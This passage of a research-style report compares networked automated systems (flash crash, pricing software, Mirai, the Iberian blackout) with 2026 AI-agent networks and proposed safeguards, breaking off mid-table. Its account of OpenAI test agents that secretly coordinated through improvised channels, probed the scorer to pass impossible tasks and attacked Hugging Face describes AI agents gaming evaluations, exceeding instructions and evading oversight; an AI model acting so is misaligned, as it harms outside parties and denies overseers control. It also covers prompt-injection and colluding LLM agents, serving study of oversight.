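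Clark and Ershov couldn't see which software each station used. If two rivals used different programs, each program may have learned separately that undercutting was unprofitable. If both used the same supplier, its program might have used data from both to coordinate their prices. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems, so a monoculture is possible. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence that any software company or petrol brand behaved anticompetitively, and they recommend a census of which stations use which software.

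Any owner could switch the software off, but one who was earning more had little incentive to. The competition authority had reason to intervene, but it probably lacked the power because competition law in most countries targets agreements between companies. A station that buys software on its own has made no agreement with its rival. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could first test programs in simulated markets and flag any that punish rivals for cutting prices.

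The public price data helped drivers shop around and made the study possible. It also let each program track its rivals' prices continuously, which a program must do to punish a price cut quickly. Visible transactions may therefore not make a network easier to govern, because the other components can monitor them too.

### The Mirai botnet

In late 2016, hackers used hundreds of thousands of security cameras and routers to attack companies the devices' owners had probably never heard of.

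Malicious software had joined the devices into a botnet called Mirai. Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked it for seven months in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*. It grew to nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, then held fairly steady at 200,000 to 300,000. The botnet peaked at about 600,000 devices in late November 2016 and shrank to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*.

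It's harder to say how many were cameras. In one set of connection records, Antonakakis and colleagues identified 36.8% of the entries as cameras or video recorders and 6.3% as routers, but couldn't identify 56.4%. If those shares held at Mirai's peak, the network had about 220,000 cameras and recorders and 38,000 routers, plus many devices of unknown type. These figures are very rough because some devices could appear in the records more than once.

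Together, the devices could send a website so much traffic that real visitors couldn't reach it. One target was Krebs on Security, a journalist's site about cybercrime, which received more than 600 gigabits a second. If 200,000 devices had shared that attack equally, each would have had to send only

$$\frac{600{,}000\text{ megabits}}{200{,}000}=3\text{ megabits a second}$$

which is roughly what a good video call uses. The French hosting company OVH reported attacks of more than 1,000 gigabits a second, according to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. An attack on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, also made many other sites hard to reach, although the devices hadn't targeted them directly. Antonakakis and colleagues counted more than 15,000 attacks in all.

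A small group of people created Mirai and chose its early targets, and the devices attacked on command from the group's server. Three men later pleaded guilty in the United States to their part in it. After someone published the source code on 30 September 2016, other people built their own versions and competed for devices. From then on Mirai was several botnets, but each still had human operators who chose its targets.

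This makes Mirai poor evidence for the strict oversight claim. The owners had lost control of their devices, but the operators controlled the network all too well. Mirai is much better evidence for Kasirzadeh's fear that criminals could turn household devices into a weapon. Her scenario is set in 2040, but this had already happened on a smaller scale years before she wrote it.

The operators could stop an attack with a command. An owner could temporarily remove a device from the botnet by restarting it, because the malicious software didn't survive a restart. But an infected camera might appear to work normally, so its owner would have no reason to restart it. Restarting it would also have made little difference to the victim unless tens of thousands of other owners did the same. The authorities could pursue the operators, but that took months. Antonakakis and colleagues published their full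 account in 2017, about a year after Mirai first appeared.

### The Iberian blackout

Power stations usually have devices that disconnect them from the grid if the voltage gets too high, because high voltage can destroy equipment. On 28 April 2025, many of these devices disconnected their stations within seconds of each other, and mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary from the association of European grid operators, describes it as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first of its kind.

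The power stations affected one another through voltage. Lightly used power lines tend to raise the voltage. Generators can hold it down by absorbing reactive power, which moves back and forth through the grid without doing useful work. If a generator that is absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises for everything still connected.

Suppose a grid is at 434 kilovolts (kV), and its power stations are set to disconnect at 435, 436, 437 and so on. Each disconnection raises the voltage by 1 kV. A small disturbance pushes the grid to 435 kV, so the first station disconnects. That raises the voltage to 436 kV, which disconnects the second, and the cascade continues until no stations are left. Every device has protected its own station as intended. If each disconnection had raised the voltage by half a kilovolt, the cascade would have stopped after one station. It would never have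 started if the lowest setting had been 440 kV.

Spain's grid had little room of this kind. It allowed up to 435 kV on its main lines, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, which left a smaller gap before stations began to disconnect. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives the sequence:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Spain loses 355 MW of generation around Granada |
| 12:33:16 | It loses another 727 MW around Badajoz |
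| 12:33:17 | It loses another 928 MW across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The ordinary power lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |

The first three losses add up to 2,010 MW, about 8% of the 25,638 MW that Digital Substation gives as Spain's total demand. According to Power Magazine, the last remaining link, a direct-current line to France, disconnected at 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the first loss.

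Several things that should have held the voltage down didn't. Earlier that day the grid had begun to oscillate, and the operators calmed it with measures that also raised the voltage, though it stayed within the normal range. Spain had large coils called shunt reactors that could absorb reactive power, but the operators had disconnected some of them when the oscillations made the voltage too low. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and there wasn't enough time to switch on the rest, which had to be done by hand.

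Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to the power they produced. If such a plant quickly reduced its output, it also absorbed less reactive power, even if the voltage was already too high. Conventional power stations had to meet their reactive power targets only 75% of the time. The rules didn't specify how they should respond to sudden changes, and a station that missed its targets faced no financial penalty.

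The grid's last safeguard, a set of automatic systems that cut off some customers to prevent a collapse when generation falls short, also made little difference. The systems worked as intended in Spain and Portugal, according to Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* (2026), but engineers had designed them for a shortage of power, not an excess of voltage.

Some of the protective devices had the wrong settings, however. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* notes that some disconnected their generators at voltages below the limits in the rules. The panel couldn't establish why most of the early disconnections happened. Many wind and solar plants reached the grid through substations that other companies owned, and EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, describes how protective devices there disconnected during the cascade. A plant that was working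 properly could therefore lose its connection because of a device its owner didn't control. Better inspections of individual sites would have found some of these faults.

ENTSO-E concluded that the blackout had no single cause. According to Power Magazine's account of the report, the panel's simulations showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented it. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the blackout had raised doubts about Spain's reliance on renewable energy and its plan to close its nuclear plants, but that the government denied these policies were to blame.

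No single operator ran the US stock market or the German petrol market. Spain's grid had an operator responsible for monitoring it and keeping it stable, but the grid still failed. Its parts were so tightly coupled that the operator's authority was of little use without equipment that could act in seconds. Restoring power took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal, and the 49-member panel published its final report almost 11 months after the blackout.

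### What the four cases have in common

| | Flash crash | Petrol stations | Mirai | Iberian blackout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job of one component | Buy or sell contracts | Set one station's price | Record video or pass on traffic | Generate power and disconnect if in danger |
| Link between components | Prices and volumes | Rivals' public prices | Commands from a server | Voltage |
| Joint effect | Prices collapsed for minutes | Drivers probably paid more | Websites became unreachable | Two countries lost power |
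| Who could stop it | The exchange, for its own contract | Each owner, for one station | The operators | The grid operators, if they had been fast enough |
| Time to a detailed explanation | Under five months | Over three years | About a year | Almost 11 months |

In each case, the network had an effect that no component could have had alone, but the effect was simple. The networks moved a price, raised a voltage or increased traffic to a website. None of them could do an unfamiliar mental task, and connecting ten times as many petrol stations wouldn't have changed that. So these cases don't support the claim that networks of specialised devices could add up to general capability.

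These cases support the oversight claim to different degrees. The petrol stations probably match its strict form most closely, because the software appears to have done what its buyers wanted and nobody had both the power and the motive to stop the result, but the harm there is also the least certain. The flash crash clearly happened, and most of its programs seem to have worked as designed, but the exchange interrupted the fall with a five-second pause. In Spain, some components had the wrong settings, and the panel recommended remedies that are already technically possible. People temporarily lost control of these networks or lacked the authority to use it, which is a serious problem but doesn't show that nobody could have controlled them.

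How well investigators can explain a failure depends partly on what the network consists of. Engineers could simulate how the Spanish grid would have behaved with more voltage control because power lines obey known physical laws. Economists could compare thousands of petrol stations, some with the software and some apparently without. Investigators of the flash crash could do neither, because it happened only once and the traders would have acted differently under different conditions. They had a nearly perfect record of the E-mini market and still argued about the cause. Better logs may therefore help less than expected when a network's components adapt to each other.

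We also can't tell from these cases how often networks fail. Three of them are well known because something went badly wrong, and economists studied the petrol stations because they suspected prices might rise. The same kinds of trading programs had run the day before the flash crash without causing one, and Europe's grid had gone more than two decades without a blackout as severe as Spain's. A fair estimate of the risk would also count uneventful days, but for most networks of specialised devices nobody records them.

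## Reports from networks of AI agents in 2026

The trading programs, petrol stations, cameras and power stations could each do one job. By 2026 there were also networks of language-model agents, and two became famous. One was Moltbook, a social network for agents. The other was a group of test agents at OpenAI that attacked the company Hugging Face in July. Most agents probably never join a network like these.

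### How common these networks are

Nobody has a reliable count of agent networks. The best available figures are for MCP servers, the programs that offer agents tools such as web search or spreadsheet editing. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) covers 19,388 of these servers, with 177,436 tools, created from November 2024 to February 2026. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads, according to Digital Watch's *Software development dominates AI agent tool usage*. Over those 16 months, the share of tools that change something, such as a file or an email, rose from 27% to 65%. The rest only fetch or analyse information.

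Agents are getting more ways to act, though not necessarily more links to each other. Reid and colleagues found few deliberate connections between agents in the companies they consulted. They add that even a customer-service system with several agents often has only one active at a time. A router picks a specialist agent, passes on the whole conversation and takes no further part, which leaves little room for miscommunication between agents.

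Consumers face fewer obstacles than companies. They can install an agent such as OpenClaw, which pursues open-ended requests, without asking a compliance department first.

### Agents that build tools for agents

*How are AI agents used?* also reports that the share of new MCP servers showing signs of AI help in the code developers saved during the first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises an earlier version of the data, which ended at 55% in January 2026, as "AI agents are being used to build their own tools".

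"Their own" is a slight overstatement, because the figure counts servers that an AI helped to write, and a person may have asked for every one of them. The figure also relies on traces that coding assistants leave behind, so it misses any AI help that left no trace and would rise if more assistants began to sign their work.

The change still matters for the capability claim. If a coding agent writes a server that looks up train times, any agent that connects to it can then plan a rail journey, although no model has improved. This is a small example of what separates Drexler's collection of services from a long list of devices, which is that something in the collection can add to it. But the agent that writes the server is a general model, so the example doesn't show that narrow tools can extend themselves. The evidence for Drexler's picture would be stronger if agents regularly met tasks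 they couldn't do, ordered new tools from other agents and used them, without a person suggesting it. The server counts don't measure how often that happens.

The worry for oversight is that nobody may have read the code closely. Claude had left traces on 3,770 servers, about a fifth of the total. If a model tends to omit a particular security check, thousands of tools with different owners could share that fault.

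Tools can also interfere with each other. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* contrasts the new market with Magentic-One, a team of agents whose makers designed the hand-offs between them, such as the web-browsing agent passing a downloaded file to the coding agent. The new market has thousands of independent servers, and nobody has planned for most of the combinations they allow.

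### A social network for agents

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a discussion site where only AI agents could post. Within three days it had more than 150,000 registered agents. They appeared to debate their own consciousness, start a religion called Crustafarianism, write manifestos against humanity and invent a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

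The number of accounts soon passed 1.5 million, but the security company Wiz found from an exposed database that only about 17,000 human accounts were behind them, or roughly one person for every 88 agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes this finding and adds that the site did not limit how fast one person could register agents. Human visitors could also post directly under an agent's name. Some of the most widely shared screenshots came from people marketing a product, or showed posts that had never existed.

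Registered accounts are a poor measure of the network's size. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports a homepage claim of more than 2.8 million agents, while *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found about 185,000 active agents.

### Who was behind the posts

Li tried to separate the agents' own activity from human prompting by looking at when they posted. An OpenClaw agent normally wakes on a schedule, perhaps every four hours, reads the site and decides whether to post. A person can prompt it at any moment. Li therefore measured how irregular each account's posts were:

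$$\text{CoV}=\frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps between posts}}{\text{average gap}}$$

An account with gaps between posts of 4, 4.5, 3.5 and 4 hours scores about 0.1. One with gaps of 6 minutes, 12 minutes, 12 minutes and 15.5 hours scores about 1.7, although the average gap is the same. Li treats accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were in the first group and 54.8% in the second.

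The lower threshold is probably too strict. Suppose an agent wakes exactly on schedule but posts only some of the time, with probability $p$ at each waking. Its score is then

$$\sqrt{1-p}$$

so an agent that posts every other time, with no human help at all, scores about 0.71 and lands in the middle group. It would have to post on more than three-quarters of its wakings to count as autonomous. Random skipping of this kind can't push a score above 1.0, though, so the human-influenced group needs another explanation. Human prompting is the obvious one, but outages or bursts of activity could contribute.

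The timing of posts also can't show who chose the subject, since a person can tell an agent to preach Crustafarianism and then leave it to post every four hours.

Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, which fits the idea that people who were actively prompting their agents came back first. But Li also reports that regular accounts were unusually common over the first few days, and attributes this to scheduled agents returning before their owners because they needed no manual work. The two explanations can't both be right, so the shutdown supports the method less firmly than the paper claims.

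Li then traced six of the themes that had made Moltbook famous.

| Theme | Timing of the first account to post it | Fall in its share of posts after the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 7.2-fold |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classified, but the site's instructions used the phrase | 3.9-fold |
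| A secret language | Not classified | 1.6-fold |

None of the six themes began with a clearly regular account, which is good reason to doubt that agents came up with them unprompted. Their decline in frequency is weaker evidence, because it happened to all six and fads fade on human websites too.

A person was probably responsible for some of the apparent coordination between agents. Four accounts wrote about 32% of the comments in Li's early data, nearly all on 5 February. When two of them commented on the same post, the second comment usually came about 12 seconds after the first. A script working through a list of posts would produce this pattern without any agreement between agents.

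Agents rarely had back-and-forth exchanges. When one agent commented on another's post, the second reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% in human social networks. Nearly 94% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment.

Other researchers have been more willing to treat Moltbook as a society. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* finds many of the statistical patterns of human communities there, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the site as having no human users in the loop, which is hard to accept given Li's evidence. The statistical patterns may not mean much. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of the upvotes, but a site can produce that kind of inequality by showing popular posts to more readers, whether those readers are humans or agents. *The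 Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open whether the agents were thinly imitating human conversation or had a social life that looks quite different from ours.

None of these papers describes Moltbook agents solving a problem together that one of them couldn't solve alone. A single agent can write a manifesto, and the network only produced more text like that, faster. This is hardly evidence that networks of narrow AI systems could add up to general capability.

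It is only slightly better evidence for the oversight claim. The site's operators were able to take the whole site offline, and did. They couldn't establish who was responsible for a post, but much of that problem came from careless design, and ordinary login checks would have helped.

### Agents that were meant to work alone

The Hugging Face incident is much stronger evidence of agents coordinating. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each test whether an agent can exploit a particular software flaw. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but some found that they could leave notes for one another in a shared service. On 8 July one of them used the service to ask for help.

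Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reconstructed what followed (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages within three hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

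Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to use couldn't produce the required result. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. This may be partly because agents with easier tasks finished and left before they found the board. The agents with impossible tasks still aimed to get a pass from the automatic scorer.

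Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seemed mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for answers. Different agents may have had different reasons, but an interest in the scorer better explains why they cooperated, because a way to fool it would help all of them, not just those working on the same task.

The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One agent with a large remaining budget took over the notes of an earlier agent with the same task and began to assign work to others. While it was active, it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board, and the agents it recruited often delegated further. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with it.

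Conventions also spread among the agents. Two agents independently created personal mailboxes a few hours apart. The first received no messages, but the second eventually did, and another agent later saw a mailbox and copied the idea. Agents also marked shared files with an owner, asked others to wait before changing them, and allowed vetoes. After a case of mistaken identity, they began to sign some messages cryptographically.

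These rules worked unevenly. In one case, an agent whose teammate had gone silent announced a countdown, waited for objections and replaced a missing file. The teammate later thanked it. In another, an agent gave others only about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and went ahead when none did.

No person prompted this cooperation directly. The investigators could match messages to the agents that wrote them and read the reasoning that preceded them, which nobody could do on Moltbook. But training had encouraged the cooperation. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and later found that some had learned during training to improvise channels when the tool was switched off, and had then been rewarded for it.

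### What the group added

Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. The clearest case concerns the scoring. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could never observe the scoring itself, but it could use the board to arrange for information about the scorer to reach the others after it had stopped. Agents with little budget left also agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results might help the rest. A lone agent with one attempt can't take that risk.

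This is a joint capability, but it depends on the rules of the test. A single agent that could make many attempts and remember them all could have sacrificed some to learn about the scorer in much the same way. The group gained from its many attempts and shared memory, and much less from its members' different skills. Most of the other work, such as hundreds of agents searching at once, was more of what one agent could do.

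The investigators ran no experiments to find out how hard each milestone was, and they say it's difficult to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. By 13 July the agents still hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer.

Within hours the agents had worked out what they were supposed to submit, but they believed the scorer would read their records and disqualify any agent that had found the answer in the wrong way. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's scorer made no such check. Hundreds of agents still spent days trying to get around it, and some warned newcomers not to look at the answer.

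About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Being copies probably helped them cooperate, as Tomašev and colleagues expected. The investigators noticed that agents often understood cryptic messages immediately, perhaps because sender and reader were the same model working on similar tasks. But copies may also be quick to accept each other's mistakes, and in this attack a wrong belief about the scorer shaped most of what the group did.

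Both models were general before they exchanged any messages. They could already read research papers, write programs and negotiate in abbreviated English, so the incident can't show that narrow systems become general when connected. A network of thermostats, for example, could share only temperature readings.

### Control of the parts and control of the whole

The activity went on for a strikingly long time, given that OpenAI owned every agent in the group and could have ended any run. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June staff investigating an alert linked it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incidents didn't grasp the significance of the messages at the time.

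The attack ended mostly without the involvement of OpenAI's incident team. A large share of the agents stopped at once early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the others the next day. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the breach on 20 July. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that OpenAI apparently hadn't known about the outside attack before Hugging Face announced it.

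So one company had authority over the whole network and still failed to oversee it, mainly because it didn't recognise that there was a network. Oversight of the German petrol market failed for a different reason, since everyone there could see the prices.

The incident fits the strict oversight claim less well because these agents individually broke their instructions, and many of their records show that they knew the attack was outside their task. Better-behaved agents might have read the same messages and declined.

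Yet being in a group may be part of why the agents behaved badly. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI* coverage, OpenAI named four patterns behind the incident, including "agents adopting goals from one another". Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined the attack. If many of them would have left Hugging Face alone without the board, testing them one at a time would have given false reassurance, as it would have with the simulated consultancies. Settling this would require comparing the agents' behaviour with and without the board, and nobody has published that comparison.

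Cutting agents off from each other altogether is unlikely to be a popular answer. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that collaboration between agents was an industry trend. His company hosts spaces where people can add their agents to a shared project with a message board.

### How far to trust the reports

Both cases became known because they were dramatic. METR had earlier documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That list leaves out uneventful runs, so it can't give a rate, but the ExploitGym figures give a rough one for a single test. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were at most 6% of them. This rate can't be applied to ordinary office agents, which have shorter jobs, more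 safeguards and fewer impossible tasks.

The evidence about the Hugging Face incident also comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The company invited the investigators, set the dates they could study, supplied the records and could remove confidential details from their report. The agreed questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about \$400,000. The investigators say that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgements about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

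To check whether the records were reasonably complete, the investigators took 100 random messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part, to read most of them. It made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that it may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was.

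Moltbook's records were public but had large gaps. About 39% of the comments in Li's data had no author's name, and Li couldn't see what owners had told their agents to do.

Neither case has a comparison group. For Moltbook, researchers would need a copy of the site where they controlled every prompt. For the Hugging Face incident, they would need to give the same agents the same tasks and budgets inside a properly sealed system, half with a message board and half without. They could then measure how much the board improved the agents' results and changed their tendency to break rules. They would probably have to use a different model, because OpenAI deactivated the main one after the incident and said that even its own researchers couldn't query it.

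## Safeguards for networks and how they have been tested

OpenAI could have switched off the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but its staff didn't recognise in time that the agents were working together. Many proposed safeguards therefore add rules and monitoring between components. Tomašev and colleagues have a detailed plan in which agents would trade with each other in controlled markets, protected by four layers of safeguards:

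- **Market design** sets the rules for dealings between agents. For example, an agent might have to pay a deposit before taking on a risky job, and lose it if it acts negligently.
- **Baseline agent safety** is a condition of entry. Each agent must resist manipulation, and authorised people must be able to stop it, along with any work it has passed to others.
- **Monitoring and oversight** means looking for trouble while the market runs, using automated tools, independent human overseers and repeated mock attacks.
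- **Regulation** comes from outside the market and includes liability law, safety standards, insurance and international agreements.

Each layer should catch some of what the others miss. If each of the four layers independently missed 10% of dangerous events, only $0.1^4$, or 0.01%, would get past all of them. But if every layer relied on the same directory to identify agents, one forged entry might get past them all.

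### Identities, permissions and patterns

In this plan, every agent would have an unforgeable cryptographic identity. The agent would sign its messages with a private key, and anyone could check the signature against a public key in a central directory. The directory would also record a legal owner with a verified identity for every agent, including those created by other agents. On Moltbook, the directory would have shown how few people were behind the 1.5 million accounts. Even a perfect directory would help less with the home batteries, because none of the 100,000 owners it listed would have done anything wrong.

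Another measure limits which agents can call which. An agent would register a role, such as data analyst, and software would give it only the tools and data that the role needs. Agents in different parts of the market couldn't contact each other directly. For example, an agent that runs code would have to go through a slow, monitored gateway to reach one that reads data. This applies the filter between the two office agents to a whole market.

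Such limits are more reliable if software outside the model enforces them. Tomašev and colleagues cite a system called CaMeL, which tracks where data came from and blocks forbidden transfers even if the model acts on a malicious message. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues report that an agent completed 77% of test tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. That is a fairly small drop, but these were tests of individual agents. In a large network, someone would have to write suitable rules for every kind of exchange.

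To detect growing joint capability, overseers would map which agents interact and look for groups whose members increasingly rely on each other. Heavy traffic alone is weak evidence, so they would also look for sudden improvements in problem-solving and a build-up of computing power. Suppose 40 agents begin to deal mostly with each other, and the share of unfamiliar test problems they can solve together rises from 20% to 60% in a month, while the best single member stays at 15%. The overseers would then have good reason to limit the group's resources and investigate.

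Existing methods for finding such groups come mostly from research on human social networks. Agents are harder to follow than people because their owners can delete, copy and restart them. Monitoring is easier when overseers know what pattern to expect. The agents in OpenAI's test were supposed to work alone, so any message between them should have raised an alarm, whether or not the group had gained new abilities.

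### Isolation and usefulness

Tomašev and colleagues propose separating the market from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. A completely isolated booking agent could plan a trip but couldn't buy a ticket. Connecting it to a payment system would let it buy the ticket, but it could also waste money. Access to email would let it send the traveller a confirmation, but it could also send their passport number to a stranger.

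They call this conflict between safety and usefulness the "leakage problem" and don't claim to have solved it. Their compromise is a market with a few monitored channels to the outside, where people approve actions before they take effect. They admit that a capable network might manipulate those people or send them more requests than they could check. They therefore recommend starting with narrow uses that are easy to control, and using them to learn which channels are safe to open.

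### One booking agent in three settings

Who can apply a safeguard depends on who has authority over the agents. Reid and colleagues divide networks into three tiers on this basis: singular governance, federated governance and open environments. A booking agent could work in all three tiers.

Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. A company that owns both the booking agent and the chatbot that sends it requests can test them together, make the booking agent check its spending limit before every payment, and shut both down, all without anyone else's permission.

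Under federated governance, several organisations agree to common rules. Suppose the company's agent joins a travel marketplace where hotels and airlines run their own agents. While the agent is negotiating with a hotel, a manager cuts the trip's budget from \$2,000 to \$1,000. The agent checked the budget only at the start, so it agrees to pay \$1,800. Reid and colleagues describe a similar mistake by an agent buying computer servers.

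The company can fix its own agent, but it can't cancel the sale on its own or inspect the hotel's agent. The marketplace could give buyers time to cancel, define words such as "confirmed", and keep a shared log in which each company signs a record of what its agents did. It could also require the companies to test their agents together.

An open environment has no agreed rules or central authority. The booking agent might search the web and find a guest house that three other agents recommend. The guest house's owner could be running all three, which is called a Sybil attack. The company can still restrict its own agent, for instance by giving it a low spending limit and making it treat every message as untrusted. Further safeguards depend on public services and voluntary standards.

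Some of those services exist. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks see when an agent, rather than the cardholder, makes a purchase. That helps the guest house identify its customer, but it doesn't help the customer check whether the guest house is real.

An agent can also move into an open environment without its owner's approval. The hotel's agent might suggest continuing the negotiation on another messaging service, outside the marketplace's control. Reid and colleagues cite a demonstration in which the security company Zenity Labs tricked an agent into opening a new chat connection and accepting messages through it from an attacker-controlled bot. Software that allows only approved connections would prevent many such moves.

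### Circuit breakers in finance

Automatic halts have a much longer record than most of these measures. Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers that would restrict agents if, for example, the number of transactions rose too quickly or a group of agents used too much computing power. The breakers might first slow some agents down or charge them more, and would pause all non-essential activity as a last resort.

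Stock exchanges already had market-wide circuit breakers when the 2010 crash happened, but the fall that day wasn't deep enough to trigger them. US regulators then introduced limits for individual shares. Under the "limit up-limit down" rules, which began in 2013, a share can't trade more than a set percentage above or below its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the limit is 5% during the main part of the day. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Regulators also lowered the thresholds for pausing the whole market to falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500 index.

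On 24 August 2015, US share prices fell sharply at the start of trading. SEC staff counted 1,278 trading halts in 471 shares and funds. Many were in exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares but trade like a single share. Arbitrage normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of its holdings, but that morning some of those shares had halted or hadn't started trading, so traders couldn't be sure what a fund was worth or protect themselves against a loss. Many stayed away, and the funds fell further. One fund of consumer-goods companies briefly dropped by about 32%, although the shares it held had fallen by only about 9%.

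The halts didn't start the fall, and they may have prevented some very bad trades. But each rule covered one share or fund, and a halt in one made it harder to price another. Halting a single agent could cause similar trouble. If a breaker stopped the booking agent after it paid for a hotel but before it bought the flight, the traveller might have a room but no way to get there. A breaker for agents therefore needs rules for finishing or undoing work in progress.

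The market-wide circuit breaker paused US trading four times in March 2020, and an industry working group concluded that the pauses had worked as intended. This is good evidence that a halt can work when one authority covers the whole market and everyone knows how trading will restart.

### When a halt speeds up selling

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The market hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day. On 7 January it hit the 5% limit within 15 minutes of opening, and after the pause it took only a minute or two to reach 7%. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening, after four trading days.

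An expected halt can make people sell sooner because they fear being unable to sell later. Suppose an investor thinks that waiting will gain her $g$ if trading continues but cost her $L$ if a halt traps her. If the chance of a halt is $h$, she does better to sell now when

$$hL>(1-h)g \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad h>\frac{g}{g+L}$$

If $g$ is 1% and $L$ is 4%, she should sell once the chance of a halt exceeds 20%. Her sale lowers the price and makes the halt more likely, which gives the next investor a reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that a breaker can lower prices, make them less stable and bring the halt closer.

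China's thresholds left little room for the market to calm down. After the first pause, investors knew that another fall of two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day. In the US, the gap is six points, and the next threshold usually brings only another 15-minute pause. The Chinese regulator blamed the magnet effect when it suspended the breaker, but investors were also worried about the economy and the currency, so it's unclear how much of the selling the breaker caused.

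Slowing agents down before stopping them should weaken the effect. If a slowdown would cost the investor only 1% instead of 4%, she would wait until the chance of it reached 50%. Tomašev and colleagues also want to keep the exact triggers secret, mainly because agents could otherwise learn to stay just below them. The drawback is that agents can't adjust to a rule they don't know.

### Fines for simulated companies

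The best test of rules for a network of AI agents is in *Institutional AI: Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets* (2026) by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, who used public rules. In their approach, called Institutional AI, the rules say what counts as a violation, what the penalty is and how an offender can return to good standing. The aim is to make good behaviour profitable even for agents that care only about profit. That requires

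$$pS\ge\pi_C-\pi_N$$

where $\pi_C$ is a company's profit per round from colluding, $\pi_N$ its profit from competing, $p$ the chance that evidence of collusion leads to a penalty, and $S$ the expected cost of the penalty. If collusion earns an extra \$300 a round and half of it leads to a penalty, the penalty must cost at least \$600.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested this in the kind of market where language-model agents had previously learned to divide up the products. Two simulated companies each decided how much of two products to make. If one company made nearly all of the first product and the other nearly all of the second, each could charge more. The researchers measured how far the companies had specialised compared with ordinary competition, and graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

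Some companies had no rules against collusion, and some had only a written ban in their instructions. For the rest, a simple program checked the public sales figures for signs of collusion. A flagged company first received a warning, then fines that rose from 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension from the market. It could earn credits towards a lower fine by competing properly again. Each of the three approaches had 90 runs, with either two copies of one model or a mixed pair drawn from GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

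| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
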